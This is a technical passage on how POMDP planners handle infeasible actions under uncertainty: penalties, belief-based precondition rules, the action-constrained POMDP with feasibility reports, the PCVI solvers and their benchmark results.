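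The reply succeeds where C is a real price, as it may be for damage to a robot. It doesn't apply to a rule that allows no exceptions, and it doesn't justify a penalty that a modeller raised until violations stopped in simulation. Even 500 runs without a violation are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of 0.6% per run. As Ayton and Williams point out, a penalty guarantees nothing about the probability of failure unless someone computes that probability for the finished policy. This is practical in a small model, so a modeller can use a penalty to find a candidate policy and then check its probability of failure separately.

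### Three rules for a belief

A precondition on beliefs needs no penalty. It has to turn a condition that may hold in some possible states and fail in others into a single yes or no, and there are three natural ways to do so:

- The strict rule allows an action if it is feasible in every state in the support.
- The permissive rule allows an action if it is feasible in at least one state in the support.
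- The threshold rule allows an action if it is feasible with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε chosen by the modeller.

Here are the probabilities for the cliff path at two beliefs over cells 1, 2 and 3:

| Action | Feasible in | Probability at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Probability at (0.04, 0.06, 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| east | cells 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| west | cells 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
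| south | cell 3 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| north | none | 0 | 0 |

At both beliefs, the strict rule allows only east, while the permissive rule allows east, west and south. The threshold rule with ε = 0.05 allows only east at the first belief, but allows east and west at the second. With ε = 0.1, it also allows south at the second belief.

The permissive rule removes only actions that are certain to be infeasible, so it offers little protection. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues point out that a robot that is actually in cell 1 could follow the rule and go west or south over the edge. They still use the rule in some versions of their planner so that it has fewer actions to consider, but in the AC-POMDP they rely on the feasibility report for safety.

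The threshold rule limits the risk of each choice to ε, but the total risk grows with the number of choices. If ε = 0.01 and an agent makes 100 choices that each carry that much risk, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one infeasible action. To keep the total risk below 1%, the modeller would need an ε of about 0.0001, which may forbid nearly everything the strict rule forbids. A chance constraint instead limits the risk over the whole run and lets the planner decide how to divide it among the choices.

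The threshold rule also allows the same risk ε whether the action saves one step or rescues a survivor. With a penalty of C, the agent can take an action when p is below D/(C + D), so it accepts more risk for a larger gain. A fixed threshold is a drawback if the modeller wants to trade risk against reward, but the modeller can set ε without knowing anything about returns.

As C grows, D/(C + D) approaches zero, and the penalty comes to rule out the same actions as the strict rule. The two still differ when no action is safe. In the four-cell path from the previous section, only east is feasible in cell 1 and only west in cell 4. If the robot is in cell 1 with probability 0.9 and in cell 4 with probability 0.1, the strict rule leaves it with no action, while a large finite penalty makes it go east, the action more likely to be feasible. The penalty is useful if the robot must act, but the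 strict rule is better if the robot can stop and call for help, because an empty set of allowed actions shows that it can't proceed safely.

### Does the strict rule forbid useful actions?

Carvalho Chanel and colleagues reject the strict rule because it may forbid useful actions. In their example, as in the one here, the rule lets the robot move only east. That leads towards the goal, but they point out that east would be the only choice even if the goal lay elsewhere.

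Contingent planning, a branch of automated planning, nevertheless uses this rule. The initial state is unknown, and the planner prepares different continuations for different observations. In Blumenthal and Shani's (2023) *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning*, a belief is a set of possible states, which corresponds to the support of a POMDP belief. An action is applicable only if its preconditions hold in every state in the set. The planner has sensing actions, which reveal whether certain facts are true without changing the world. If a useful action is not yet applicable, the planner can first gather the information that makes it applicable.

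On the cliff path, suppose the robot has a sensing action, look, that is feasible in every cell and reveals without error whether there is a drop to the south. Moves always succeed, the goal is south of cell 3, and the robot may start in any of the three cells. The strict rule allows east and look at the start, and the following plan always reaches the goal:

1. Look. If there is no drop to the south, the robot is in cell 3, so it goes south.
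2. If there is a drop, the robot is in cell 1 or 2. East is feasible in both, so it goes east and looks again.
3. If there is now no drop, the robot is in cell 3 and goes south. If there is a drop, it is in cell 2, so it goes east and then south.

The plan takes two actions if the robot starts in cell 3, four from cell 2 and five from cell 1, and it never takes an action that could be infeasible. The same method works for a goal to the west. A robot that may be in cell 1 or 2 can't safely go west, but after moving east it is in cell 2 or 3, and west is feasible in both. The objection is right that the strict rule restricts the first move, but the robot can still reach a goal to the south or west.

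The objection is stronger when sensing is unreliable. Suppose look gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. However often it reports no drop, cells 1 and 2 keep a positive probability, so the strict rule never allows the robot to go south based on these readings. Blumenthal and Shani show how to represent a noisy sensor in contingent planning, using the example of a robot that has to detect a wall. They replace the noisy observation with an exact observation of a green light, which comes on at random but more often when there is a wall. The robot then knows whether the light is on but not whether there is a wall, so the light can't establish that a precondition about the wall holds.

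In that situation the designer has to install a better sensor or accept some risk. With the position sensor described earlier, which is right 90% of the time, three readings in favour of cell 3 reduce the probability that the robot is in cell 1 to 1/730. The threshold rule with ε = 0.01 would then allow the robot to go south, but the strict rule would forbid it after any number of such readings.

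### How planning software selects legal actions

The strict rule requires the planner to know the belief's whole support, which is a problem for planners that represent the belief by samples, such as Silver and Veness's POMCP. If cell 1 has probability 0.001, then 37% of the time none of 1,000 independent samples will be cell 1, and a planner that tests west against them will wrongly treat west as feasible in every possible state. If the probability is 0.0001, this happens 90% of the time. Testing actions against samples is therefore closer to the threshold rule, with an ε that depends on the number of samples and on chance.

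Another mistake is to take the legal actions from the sampled state. Each POMCP simulation starts from one sampled state s, and the mistake is to let the simulation choose from A(s). On the cliff path, the search would then try south only in simulations that start in cell 3, where it succeeds. If success earned 10, south would average 10 in the search tree, although it is fatal in two of the three cells, and the planner might well choose it for the real robot. The legal actions at a node must depend only on the history, because the agent will have only the history when it acts.

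Blumenthal and Shani avoid both mistakes in their version of POMCP. When the search reaches a new node, it adds only actions whose preconditions are certain to hold given the history. To check this, the planner works backwards through the past actions and observations, a technique called regression. Suppose the robot started in cell 1 or 2 and has moved east once. It can move south only from cell 3, which it would have reached only if it had started in cell 2. Since it may have started in cell 1, south is not applicable. A logic solver checks this last step against a formula that describes all possible initial states. If actions are deterministic, the test accounts for every possible state, however improbable.

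A similar problem arises beyond the tree, where POMCP estimates values by simulating further actions under a simple rule. If this rule uses the sampled state, the simulated agent goes straight south from cell 3 without looking, so the planner assigns no value to looking. Blumenthal and Shani therefore propose a rule that tracks a set of states, allows an action only if its preconditions hold in all of them, and removes states that are inconsistent with a simulated observation. They report that this rule guides the search much better in domains where the agent has to gather information in complex ways.

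General-purpose POMDP libraries mostly leave the choice of rule to the modeller. In POMDPs.jl, a widely used interface for the Julia programming language, the modeller can define the available actions for the whole problem, for a state or for a belief, according to its *API Documentation*. For a belief, the modeller writes a function that returns the allowed actions and may use the latest observation. The library therefore supports all three belief rules.

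It is easy to write the permissive rule by mistake. *Belief associated with initial state and restricting actions for certain states*, an online discussion about using POMDPs.jl with POMCP, includes a reply suggesting code that returns a limited set of actions if every state in the support meets a certain condition, and the full set otherwise. If the condition marks states in which some actions are infeasible, this code drops those actions only when the planner is certain that they are infeasible. The strict rule would return the full set only if no state in the support met the condition. The two rules give the same result when the condition concerns something the agent observes, because it then holds in either all states in the support or none. They can differ on the cliff path. If the condition were "the robot is in cell 1", the suggested code would still allow west at a belief of 0.99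 for cell 1 and 0.01 for cell 2.

As Hahsler explains in the help page *Available Actions*, the pomdp package for the R language penalizes an unavailable action with an immediate reward of minus infinity. In exact arithmetic, this penalty enforces the strict rule wherever a safe action exists, since any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity. It also makes all actions equally bad where none is safe, however much their risks differ. In computer arithmetic, zero times infinity is undefined, so a solver that multiplies rewards by probabilities must treat states of probability zero separately, or the undefined result will spread through the calculation. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues consider such special handling of infinite values error-prone in complex solvers.

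Even a correct definition of the legal actions has no effect if the solver doesn't use it. In *Defining subset of available actions when using ValueIteration*, anachristinaac, a user of the Python library pomdp-py, describes modelling a commuter who can take the train, drive or cycle from home. The model made the available actions depend on the state. But when the agent was certain that it was at home, the value-iteration solver chose to wait, an action available only in other states. Waiting gave a reward of −1,000, and the next belief update assigned probability zero to every state. The user traced the problem to the solver, which retrieved the list of actions without specifying a state and so received all of them.

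## A model in which the feasible actions are revealed before each choice

In an action-constrained POMDP (AC-POMDP), the agent receives the set A(s) of actions feasible in the hidden state s before each choice, and it may choose only from that set. The cliff robot therefore learns which moves are safe, which it could not learn from penalties or preconditions on beliefs. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues proposed the idea in a 2011 workshop paper. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Planification de perception et de mission en environnement incertain* (Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel, 2013), defined the model formally. *Properly Acting Under Partial Observability with Action Feasibility Constraints* (Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2013) then presented it at a machine learning conference.

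### The feasibility report

The model keeps the states, transitions and rewards of an ordinary POMDP. It adds an indicator F(a, s), which is 1 if action a is feasible in state s and 0 otherwise. A second indicator compares a whole set of actions U with the state:

I(U, s) = [product of F(a, s) over all a in U] × [product of 1 − F(a, s) over all a not in U]

The first product is 1 only if every action in U is feasible in s, and the second is 1 only if every other action is infeasible. So I(U, s) = 1 exactly when U = A(s). In cell 2 of the cliff path, where the feasible actions are east and west, I({east, west}, 2) = 1 but I({east}, 2) = 0. A robot that receives the report {east} therefore learns that east is feasible and that west and south are infeasible.

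Each time step runs as follows:

1. The agent receives the report U = A(s) and updates its belief.
2. It chooses an action a from U and earns R(s, a).
3. The state changes to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′).
4. The agent receives an ordinary observation o and updates its belief again. The next step starts with a report of A(s′).

The first report comes before the first action, when an agent in the basic model has only b₀ to go on.

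The report is always exact, although ordinary observations may be noisy. The thesis describes a robot that looks for its goal with a camera and detects walls with a laser scanner. Image processing makes mistakes, so its output is treated as an ordinary observation, while the scanner is accurate enough to supply the report. The thesis also models a helicopter that searches three zones for a particular model of car and lands beside it. The helicopter may change zone only at an altitude of 40 metres. It may change its viewing angle or land only at 30 metres, and landing also requires clear ground. The report gives the altitude and whether landing is possible, but the helicopter must still identify the car from unreliable images.

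The agent is safe because it chooses from U, and U = A(s), so its action is feasible in the true state. Its safety doesn't depend on its belief. A robot with a badly wrong belief may walk away from the goal, but it can't choose a fatal move as long as the reports are correct.

### Updating the belief in two stages

The probability of receiving report U at belief b, and the belief that follows it, are

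P(U | b) = Σₛ I(U, s) b(s)

b_U(s) = I(U, s) b(s) / P(U | b)

This update removes every state whose feasible set differs from U and rescales the probabilities of the rest. After the agent acts and receives an observation, it applies the usual Bayes formula with b_U in place of b.

To see both stages at work, insert a cell 2b between cells 2 and 3 of the cliff path, with the same feasible set as cell 2, {east, west}. The robot starts in cell 1, 2, 2b or 3 with probability 1/4 each. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot also has a camera, which signals that the goal is near with probability 0.8 in cell 3 and 0.2 elsewhere. Suppose the first report is {east, west}, the robot moves east, the camera signals the goal, and the second report is again {east, west}:

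| Belief | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 2b | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| after the first report | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| after moving east | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| after the camera signal | 0 | 0.045 | 0.227 | 0.727 |
| after the second report | 0 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0 |

The first report of feasible actions leaves a probability of one half on each of two cells, so the robot knows which actions are feasible but is still unsure which cell it is in. The camera signal makes cell 3 the most likely, but the second report omits south, which is feasible in cell 3, so the robot cannot be there.

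The robot would reach the same final belief if it processed the second report before the camera signal. The report and the signal are independent given the new state and the action, so the pair (o, U) works like a single observation with probability O(s′, a, o) · I(U, s′).

After any report U, every state in the belief's support has feasible set U. The thesis proves this as a theorem, though it follows directly from the formula for b_U, which is zero wherever A(s) differs from U. The strict and permissive rules for preconditions on beliefs therefore both allow exactly the actions in U.

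### The optimality equations

The value of a belief depends on whether the agent has received the current report. Let V be the value after the report and W the value before it. For a belief b that already reflects report U,

V(b) = max over a in U of [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) W(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. For a belief that does not yet reflect the report,

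W(b) = Σ_U P(U | b) V(b_U)

The first equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation in that its maximum covers only U. The second takes an average because the planner can't know in advance which report will arrive. (The workshop paper leaves γ out of its version of the first equation, but includes it in the convergence proof.)

Take the four cells again, now with moves that always succeed. Going south from cell 3 reaches the goal, earns 10 and ends the run. All other moves earn nothing, γ is 0.9, and the robot has two moves left. The possible reports are:

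- {east, west, south}, with probability 1/4. The robot is in cell 3, goes south and earns 10.
- {east, west}, with probability 1/2. The robot goes east, which takes it to cell 3 with probability 1/2. The next report shows whether it is there, so its expected return is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.
- {east}, with probability 1/4. The robot is in cell 1, too far away to reach the goal in time, and earns 0.

The value before the report is therefore 2.5 + 2.25 + 0 = 4.75. Without reports or any other useful observations, a robot that follows the strict rule could never go south, so its value would be 0.

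Carvalho Chanel and colleagues prove that repeated use of these equations converges. Take any two guesses V₁ and V₂ at the value function, and let L be the operation that computes a new value function from an old one. At a belief b, suppose LV₁ is the larger of the two new values, and let a* be the action that attains it. The agent could also have chosen a* under V₂, because both maxima cover the same set U, so LV₂(b) is at least the value of a* under V₂. The immediate rewards cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

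LV₁(b) − LV₂(b) ≤ γ × [average of V₁ − V₂ over the beliefs that may follow] ≤ γ × [largest difference between V₁ and V₂]

Each round thus shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its initial size. The proof requires every reachable state to have at least one feasible action, since otherwise the maximum would be over an empty set. It also assumes that each round updates all beliefs, so it does not bound the error of a point-based solver, which updates only a sample of them.

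### Alpha-vectors on separate regions

In an ordinary POMDP, an alpha-vector has a value for every state. In an AC-POMDP, a plan that starts with south has no value in cell 1, because the robot can't carry it out there. With two moves left, the best plans for each first action have these vectors:

| First action | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 2b | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| east | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
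| west | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| south | – | – | – | 10 |

The beliefs over four cells form a tetrahedron, and each corner represents certainty that the robot is in a particular cell. The vector for east covers the whole tetrahedron. The vector for west covers only the face opposite cell 1, and the vector for south covers a single corner. After the report {east, west}, the belief lies on the edge between cells 2 and 2b, so the planner compares only the vectors for east and west.

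To compute W, the planner masks the vectors. For each report U, it sets all entries to zero except those for states with A(s) = U. Substituting b_U into the second optimality equation cancels P(U | b) and gives

W(b) = Σ_U max over α of [ Σ α(s) b(s) over the states with A(s) = U ]

where the maximum covers the vectors whose first action is in U. At the uniform belief, the report {east, west} selects the vector for east and contributes 9 × 1/4 = 2.25. The report {east, west, south} selects the vector for south and contributes 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. Joining the selected pieces gives the vector (0, 0, 9, 10). No single first action has this vector, because the robot goes east in some cells and south in another.

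W is piecewise linear and convex, like the value function of an ordinary POMDP. Each term in its formula is a maximum of finitely many linear functions, and a sum of such maxima is also a maximum of finitely many linear functions. A joined vector is exact at the belief for which the planner built it and never too high anywhere else, provided that the vectors it came from are the values of real plans. These conclusions are stronger than those of Carvalho Chanel and colleagues, who describe W as non-linear in the belief and treat a joined vector as a local approximation.

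### PCVI and its relaxed version

PCVI (PreCondition Value Iteration) adapts PBVI, the point-based solver of Pineau and colleagues, to these equations. The workshop paper introduced the algorithm, and the thesis sets it out in full. It starts by finding every first report that is possible under b₀, conditions b₀ on each one, and puts the resulting beliefs into its sample. It then repeats the following steps:

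1. For each action a, observation o and next report U, it takes the current vectors whose first action is in U. It projects each one back through a, which means computing for every state s the discounted value γ Σ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) I(U, s′) α(s′), summed over s′. If a is infeasible in s, it sets the entry to zero.
2. For each sampled belief and each action in that belief's feasible set, it picks the best projection for every pair (o, U), adds these up and adds the immediate reward.
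3. It keeps the vector with the highest value at that belief.
4. It extends the sample by simulating feasible actions from the old beliefs and keeping the new beliefs that lie farthest from the existing ones.

The algorithm stops after a set number of rounds, or when the values at the sampled beliefs change by less than a chosen tolerance.

The zeros in step 1 are placeholders. They cause no errors here because PCVI uses a vector only at beliefs where its first action is feasible in every possible state, and those beliefs give the states with placeholders probability zero. A vector for east that PCVI computed after the report {east} can also be used after {east, west}, since both reports allow east, the first action in the plan.

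The thesis calls this version PCVI1 and also proposes a faster one, PCVI2. PCVI1 can use a different vector for each possible next report, whereas PCVI2 chooses one vector for each ordinary observation and uses it whatever the next report is. In the formula, this moves the sum over reports inside the maximum. The indicators I(U, s′) then add up to one for every s′, so the reports disappear from the calculation. With nine possible reports, PCVI2 computes one ninth as many projections as PCVI1. Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch describe the saving as exponential, which is true when the number of possible reports grows exponentially with the number of actions.

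However, PCVI2 computes a less accurate value. Suppose the robot has three moves left, is in cell 2 or 2b with probability 1/2 each, and considers going east. It will then be in cell 2b or 3 with two moves left. From cell 2b it can earn 9, by going east and then south, and from cell 3 it can earn 10. The next report will show which cell it is in, so going east is worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. PCVI2 must use one vector for both cells. The vector for east averages 4.5 and the vector for south averages 5, so PCVI2 values the move at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the robot could instead collect a guaranteed reward of 6, PCVI2 would choose that and lose 2.55 in expected value. The robot would still be safe, because it still chooses only from the reported set.

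The thesis argues that PCVI2's value is a lower bound on the true value because the maximum of a sum can't exceed the sum of the maxima. That argument requires the same vectors to be available on both sides of the inequality, but PCVI2 also uses vectors in states where their first action is infeasible, and treats the placeholder zero there as a return. If returns can't be negative, zero is never too high and the bound holds. If they can be negative, the bound can fail. Suppose every move has a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the goal, and the robot is in cell 2b or 3 with probability 1/2 each and has enough moves left. The true value is −1 from cell 3 and −1.9 from cell 2b, for an average of −1.45. The vector for south has −1 for cell 3 and a placeholder of 0 for cell 2b, which average −0.5, so PCVI2 would overestimate the value. Replacing the zeros with a number below every possible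 return, such as −10 for γ = 0.9, would restore the bound. The problem is relevant to the thesis's helicopter mission and random grids, which both have movement costs.

### How many reports a planner must consider

Carvalho Chanel and colleagues plan for every non-empty set of actions, of which there are 2^|A| − 1. They say the extra step multiplies the worst-case complexity by this number, and they accept this increase in exchange for a guarantee that the agent never takes an infeasible action.

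Most of these sets never occur. Each state has exactly one feasible set, so there can't be more different reports than states. Four actions give 15 non-empty sets, but the thesis finds only five on the cliff robot's full map: {east}, {east, west}, {east, west, south}, {north} and {west}. The workshop paper's version of RockSample, a standard benchmark in which a rover collects rocks, has nine actions and 257 states. Nine actions give 511 non-empty sets, so at least 254 can't occur. Impossible sets have probability zero and drop out of the equation for W. The thesis counts only sets that match some state.

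The workshop paper also reduces the number of candidate sets. One variant of its planner intersects each set with the actions that the permissive rule allows. At a belief over cells 1, 2 and 3, these actions are east, west and south, which leaves seven sets instead of 15. Only three reports are possible at that belief, and a planner can find them directly by listing the feasible sets of the states in the support. Any report with positive probability is one of these feasible sets, and the intersection leaves it unchanged, so such a planner does not need the intersection.

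The limit of one report per state is less helpful when the state consists of many variables. A building with 30 lockable doors has more than a billion combinations of locked and unlocked doors. If the agent has one action for each door, there are also more than a billion possible reports. But at any belief, the planner needs to consider only the reports that could follow its next action, and these may be few.

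In some problems, even a single report of the feasible actions would be too long to write down. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) studies operations research problems in which the agent sees the state but has to choose many interdependent quantities at once. Constraints define the feasible set implicitly, and the number of feasible actions often grows too fast to list them all. Masking infeasible actions does not work in general, because it needs a manageable list of candidates. A report would have to describe the constraints instead, and PCVI would be impractical because it loops over actions one at a time.

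The workshop paper is also wrong about why extra computation is needed. The extra time goes to planning for the additional information, and restricting the choice of actions saves some time. An ordinary POMDP whose observations include the feasible set has just as many pairs (o, U) to consider. According to the thesis, a backup in the ordinary model takes time proportional to the number of all actions for each sampled belief, while in PCVI the time is proportional to the number of actions in the reported set. The other factors, including the number of reports, are the same for both. In a two-storey maze with nine possible reports, the ordinary model has five actions and the average feasible set contains 3.5, so by this estimate PCVI should be about 1.4 times as fast.

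### Is a new kind of model necessary?

The 2011 paper gives two reasons not to simply add the feasible set to the observations of an ordinary POMDP, even if the pair (o, U) works like a single observation. First, a robot with a uniform initial belief could make a fatal first move, because it has not yet received an observation. Second, even after an observation that excludes south, the planner might choose south, because the Bellman equation maximizes over all actions.

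The first objection is correct for the basic model, but the modeller can meet it in two ways. One is to give the agent a report before its first action, as the AC-POMDP does. The other is to add an action that does nothing, so that the agent can wait for its first observation. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel does this when she tests ordinary solvers. Waiting uses up a step, which reduces the expected return by 10% at γ = 0.9. Adding the action also changes the problem if the agent can use it again later to collect more observations.

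The second objection is wrong about timing but contains a valid point about the maximum. In *Modélisation de la faisabilité d’action dans le POMDP avec des préconditions booléennes*, a French version of the workshop paper, Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2011) state that the agent would by definition learn its feasible actions after the decision. That is true of the decision just made, but the observation that follows one action arrives before the next, so from the second action onwards the agent learns its feasible actions before it chooses. Its belief is also the same as in the AC-POMDP, because the two-stage update gives the same result as a single update with (o, U).

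Knowing which actions are feasible does not by itself stop a planner from choosing an infeasible one. A robot may know for certain that it is in cell 1, but if its model does not mark a fall as bad, the planner has no reason to avoid one. The modeller must therefore either maximize over only the actions reported as feasible or penalize the others. Penalties are far more effective when the feasible actions are reported, because no action then has a small but positive probability of being infeasible.

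A moderate penalty is then enough. Let M be the penalty, which replaces the reward of an infeasible action, and let Vmax and Vmin be upper and lower bounds on the optimal value. An infeasible action is worth at most −M + γVmax, while the best feasible action is worth at least Vmin. An optimal policy therefore never takes an infeasible action if

M > γVmax − Vmin

In the workshop paper's cliff example, the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. If the robot can earn the reward only once and receives a report before every choice, any penalty above 0.9 is enough to prevent violations, but in the paper's own test a penalty of 50 failed to prevent them.

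The thesis proves the equivalence by converting an AC-POMDP into an ordinary POMDP with observations (o, U), keeping the initial report, and giving every infeasible action a reward of minus infinity. At a belief that follows report U, any action outside U is infeasible in every possible state, so its value is minus infinity. The maximum over all actions is therefore attained by an action in U, which makes the two optimality equations identical. Any optimal policy for the ordinary POMDP is thus also optimal for the AC-POMDP.

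For practical use, the thesis replaces minus infinity with a number below a lower bound on the optimal value. This is enough if an infeasible action ends the run. If the agent can continue, the penalty must also outweigh what the agent might earn later, the term γVmax above. Suppose Vmin is 0, γ is 0.9, and going through a forbidden gate leads directly to a goal worth 1. A value of −0.5 is below the lower bound, but going through the gate is still worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, more than a safe alternative worth 0.

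By 2013, the case for the AC-POMDP had changed. The workshop paper argued that ordinary POMDPs couldn't guarantee feasible actions even with the extra observations. Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch instead compare AC-POMDPs with "equivalent but unstructured POMDPs" and argue that solvers benefit from the explicit structure. This agrees with an older view of preconditions. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning with Markov decision processes, lets the agent attempt every action in any state, with failure or disaster as a possible effect. It calls preconditions "often a computational convenience rather than a representational necessity". Blumenthal and Shani likewise value them mainly for reducing the number of actions a planner has to consider.

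Even the structure of the AC-POMDP is less distinctive than the thesis suggests. A mixed-observability MDP (MOMDP) divides the state into a visible part x and a hidden part y, and its solvers keep a separate collection of alpha-vectors for each x. The thesis distinguishes the two models because several states can produce the same report in an AC-POMDP, whereas each visible value in a MOMDP has its own observation. But a modeller can let x be the feasible set and let y identify the state among those with that set. Each x then has its own report, even though several states share that x. The remaining difference is that the AC-POMDP planner chooses only from the reported set.

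That restriction still has a practical advantage over a penalty. The equivalence concerns optimal policies, and most solvers find only approximate ones. An approximate solver may estimate the value of a penalized action inaccurately and choose it, as one did in some of the thesis's grid problems. Removing the action from the options prevents the agent from choosing it, even when the computed values are wrong.

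### When the report contradicts the belief

If no state in the support has the reported feasible set, P(U | b) is zero and the first stage of the update divides by zero. This can happen only if the model is wrong or the agent doesn't compute its belief exactly. For example, the modeller may have given the true state an initial probability of zero, a transition may occur that the model treats as impossible, or the agent may represent its belief by samples, none of which matches the report.

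Carvalho Chanel and colleagues propose resetting the belief but do not specify the new one. A natural choice is to spread the probability evenly over all states whose feasible set is U. They also describe the contradiction too narrowly, as a case in which none of the reported actions is feasible in any state in the support. Suppose the robot is certain that it is in cell 2, where east and west are feasible, and receives the report {east}. East appears in both sets, but P({east} | b) is zero because {east} is not the feasible set of cell 2. A program should therefore detect the contradiction by testing whether P(U | b) is zero.

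A report that the robot considers unlikely but possible triggers no such alarm. If the robot gives cell 1 a probability of 0.001 and receives {east}, Bayes' rule moves all of the probability to cell 1 in one step. On the four-cell path this is right if the report is correct, but if it is wrong, the robot replaces a good belief with a bad one and may also choose from a set of actions that includes fatal ones.

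## What the experiments show about information and restriction

In the AC-POMDP, the agent receives a report of its feasible actions, and the planner considers only those actions. The AC-POMDP therefore differs from an ordinary POMDP in both what the agent knows and what it may choose. Two sets of experiments, from 2011 and 2013, can be used together to estimate the effect of each difference separately.

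### Eight benchmarks

Carvalho Chanel and colleagues used eight standard POMDP benchmarks with between 11 and 257 states. Five are navigation problems, two (aircraft and iff) concern the use of a radar, and the last is RockSample. They compared five planners:

- PBVI and HSVI2, which solved the ordinary POMDP with a penalty for infeasible actions
- PCVI with the support only, which applied the permissive rule and received no report
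- PCVI with the report
- PCVI with both the report and the permissive rule

The penalty was 100 in RockSample, 30 in iff, 10 in tiger-grid and 1 in the other five problems. These are the average rewards over 500 simulated runs:

| Problem | PBVI | HSVI2 | PCVI, support only | PCVI, report | PCVI, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze4x3 | 0.089 | 0.015 | 0.072 | 0.540 | 0.552 |
| maze4x5x2 | 0.061 | −0.077 | −0.064 | 0.634 | 0.470 |
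| hallway | 0.470 | 0.480 | 0.482 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| hallway2 | 0.204 | 0.258 | 0.202 | 0.310 | 0.344 |
| aircraft | 12.84 | 13.26 | 12.13 | 14.30 | 15.02 |
| iff | 7.262 | −7.163 | 7.746 | 7.257 | 8.425 |
| tiger-grid | 0.579 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.625 | 0.632 |
| RockSample 4x4 | 16.29 | 18.15 | 16.77 | 16.36 | 15.81 |

PCVI with the report earned more than PBVI in seven problems and almost the same in iff. The rewards include the penalties, so a planner could earn less either by missing the goal or by taking infeasible actions on the way. In maze4x3, successful runs averaged between four and five steps with every planner. At a discount factor of 0.9, one extra step reduces the value of the goal by only 10%, so most of PBVI's shortfall there must come from penalties and failed runs.

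The last two columns show roughly how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the model. After a report, the permissive rule allows exactly the reported actions, so both versions have the same optimal policy. Yet they earned 0.634 and 0.470 in maze4x5x2, and 7.257 and 8.425 in iff. The differences must come from the sampled beliefs, the random simulations or the implementation. Given this variation and the lack of reported margins of error, a difference such as 7.262 against 7.746 in iff means little. The gains in the two mazes are much too large to attribute to this variation.

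### Raising the penalty

Carvalho Chanel and colleagues also tested penalties of 1, 5, 10 and 50 in maze4x3 and hallway, and 1, 5 and 10 in hallway2. In maze4x3, the standard model still led to infeasible actions at a penalty of 50. In the hallway problems, infeasible actions became rarer as the penalty rose.

Larger penalties also made PBVI's policies reach the goal less often. HSVI2's policies continued to reach it but took more infeasible actions. PCVI with the report reached the goal in almost every run and needed no penalty.

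PCVI needed fewer steps on average than the other planners in maze4x3 but slightly more in the hallway problems. Step counts are harder to interpret because the averages cover only runs that reached the goal. A policy that fails from the most difficult starting positions can look fast because its long runs are left out. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues explain PBVI's low step counts this way.

PCVI with the report took no infeasible actions. The simulated reports were always correct, so a violation would have meant a programming error.

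### Where the gain comes from

The 2011 experiments cover three of the four possible combinations of information and restriction:

| | All actions allowed, with a penalty | Choice restricted |
|---|---|---|
| No report | PBVI, HSVI2 | PCVI, support only |
| Report | not tested | PCVI, report |

The earlier cliff path example shows why the missing combination matters. The robot was equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 3, had one move left and earned 10 for going south from cell 3. Observing the feasible set raised its expected return from 0 to 5. Without this observation, a penalty of 50 makes going south worth 5 − 25 = −20, so the robot goes east, and adding the permissive rule makes no difference. With the observation, its expected return is 5 whether the planner removes infeasible actions or penalizes them, so the whole gain comes from the information.

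The maze results fit this pattern. In maze4x3, restricting the choice without a report left the reward close to PBVI's (0.072 against 0.089), while adding the report raised it to 0.540. This comparison does not fully separate the effects of information and restriction, because the permissive rule restricts the choice much less than the rule PCVI applies after a report.

How much the report helps also depends on what the agent already observes. As Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel explains, the original hallway problem gives the robot an imprecise view of the surrounding walls. There, the report mainly corrects sensor errors, and the reward rose only from 0.482 to 0.516. An average of 500 returns between 0 and 1 can have a standard error of up to 0.022, so even that rise may be due to chance.

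In the standard version of RockSample, the rover starts in a known cell and its moves never fail, so it always knows whether its cell contains a rock, and the report adds no information. The choice of solver mattered more here than the choice of model. PBVI and the three versions of PCVI all earned between 15.81 and 16.77, while HSVI2 earned 18.15.

### Giving a standard solver the same report

Carvalho Chanel and colleagues left out the fourth combination because they believed that standard solvers could not handle the report correctly as an observation. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel tested it in her 2013 thesis. She used the conversion to an ordinary POMDP described in the previous section, with a finite penalty and an action for awaiting the first report. In the hallway problems, she also made the wall observations exact. PBVI solved the converted problems, and PCVI1, the full version of PCVI,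 solved the originals:

| Problem | Reward, PBVI with report | Reward, PCVI1 | Steps, PBVI with report | Steps, PCVI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze4x5x2 | 0.749 | 0.784 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| hallway | 0.618 | 0.658 | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| hallway2 | 0.672 | 0.707 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

Both planners reached the goal in every run. PBVI took about one more step, which Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel attributes to the initial wait. The wait can also explain PBVI's lower rewards. If the discount factor was 0.95, the usual value for these benchmarks, a one-step delay would reduce PCVI1's rewards to 0.745, 0.625 and 0.672, almost exactly what PBVI earned. Restricting the choice therefore brought no visible gain in reward in these three problems once both planners had the same information.

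Without the report, PBVI earned only 0.061 in maze4x5x2 in 2011. Something else must also have changed between the two studies, since PCVI's reward rose from 0.634 to 0.784. But PCVI's rise of 0.15 is much smaller than PBVI's rise of 0.69.

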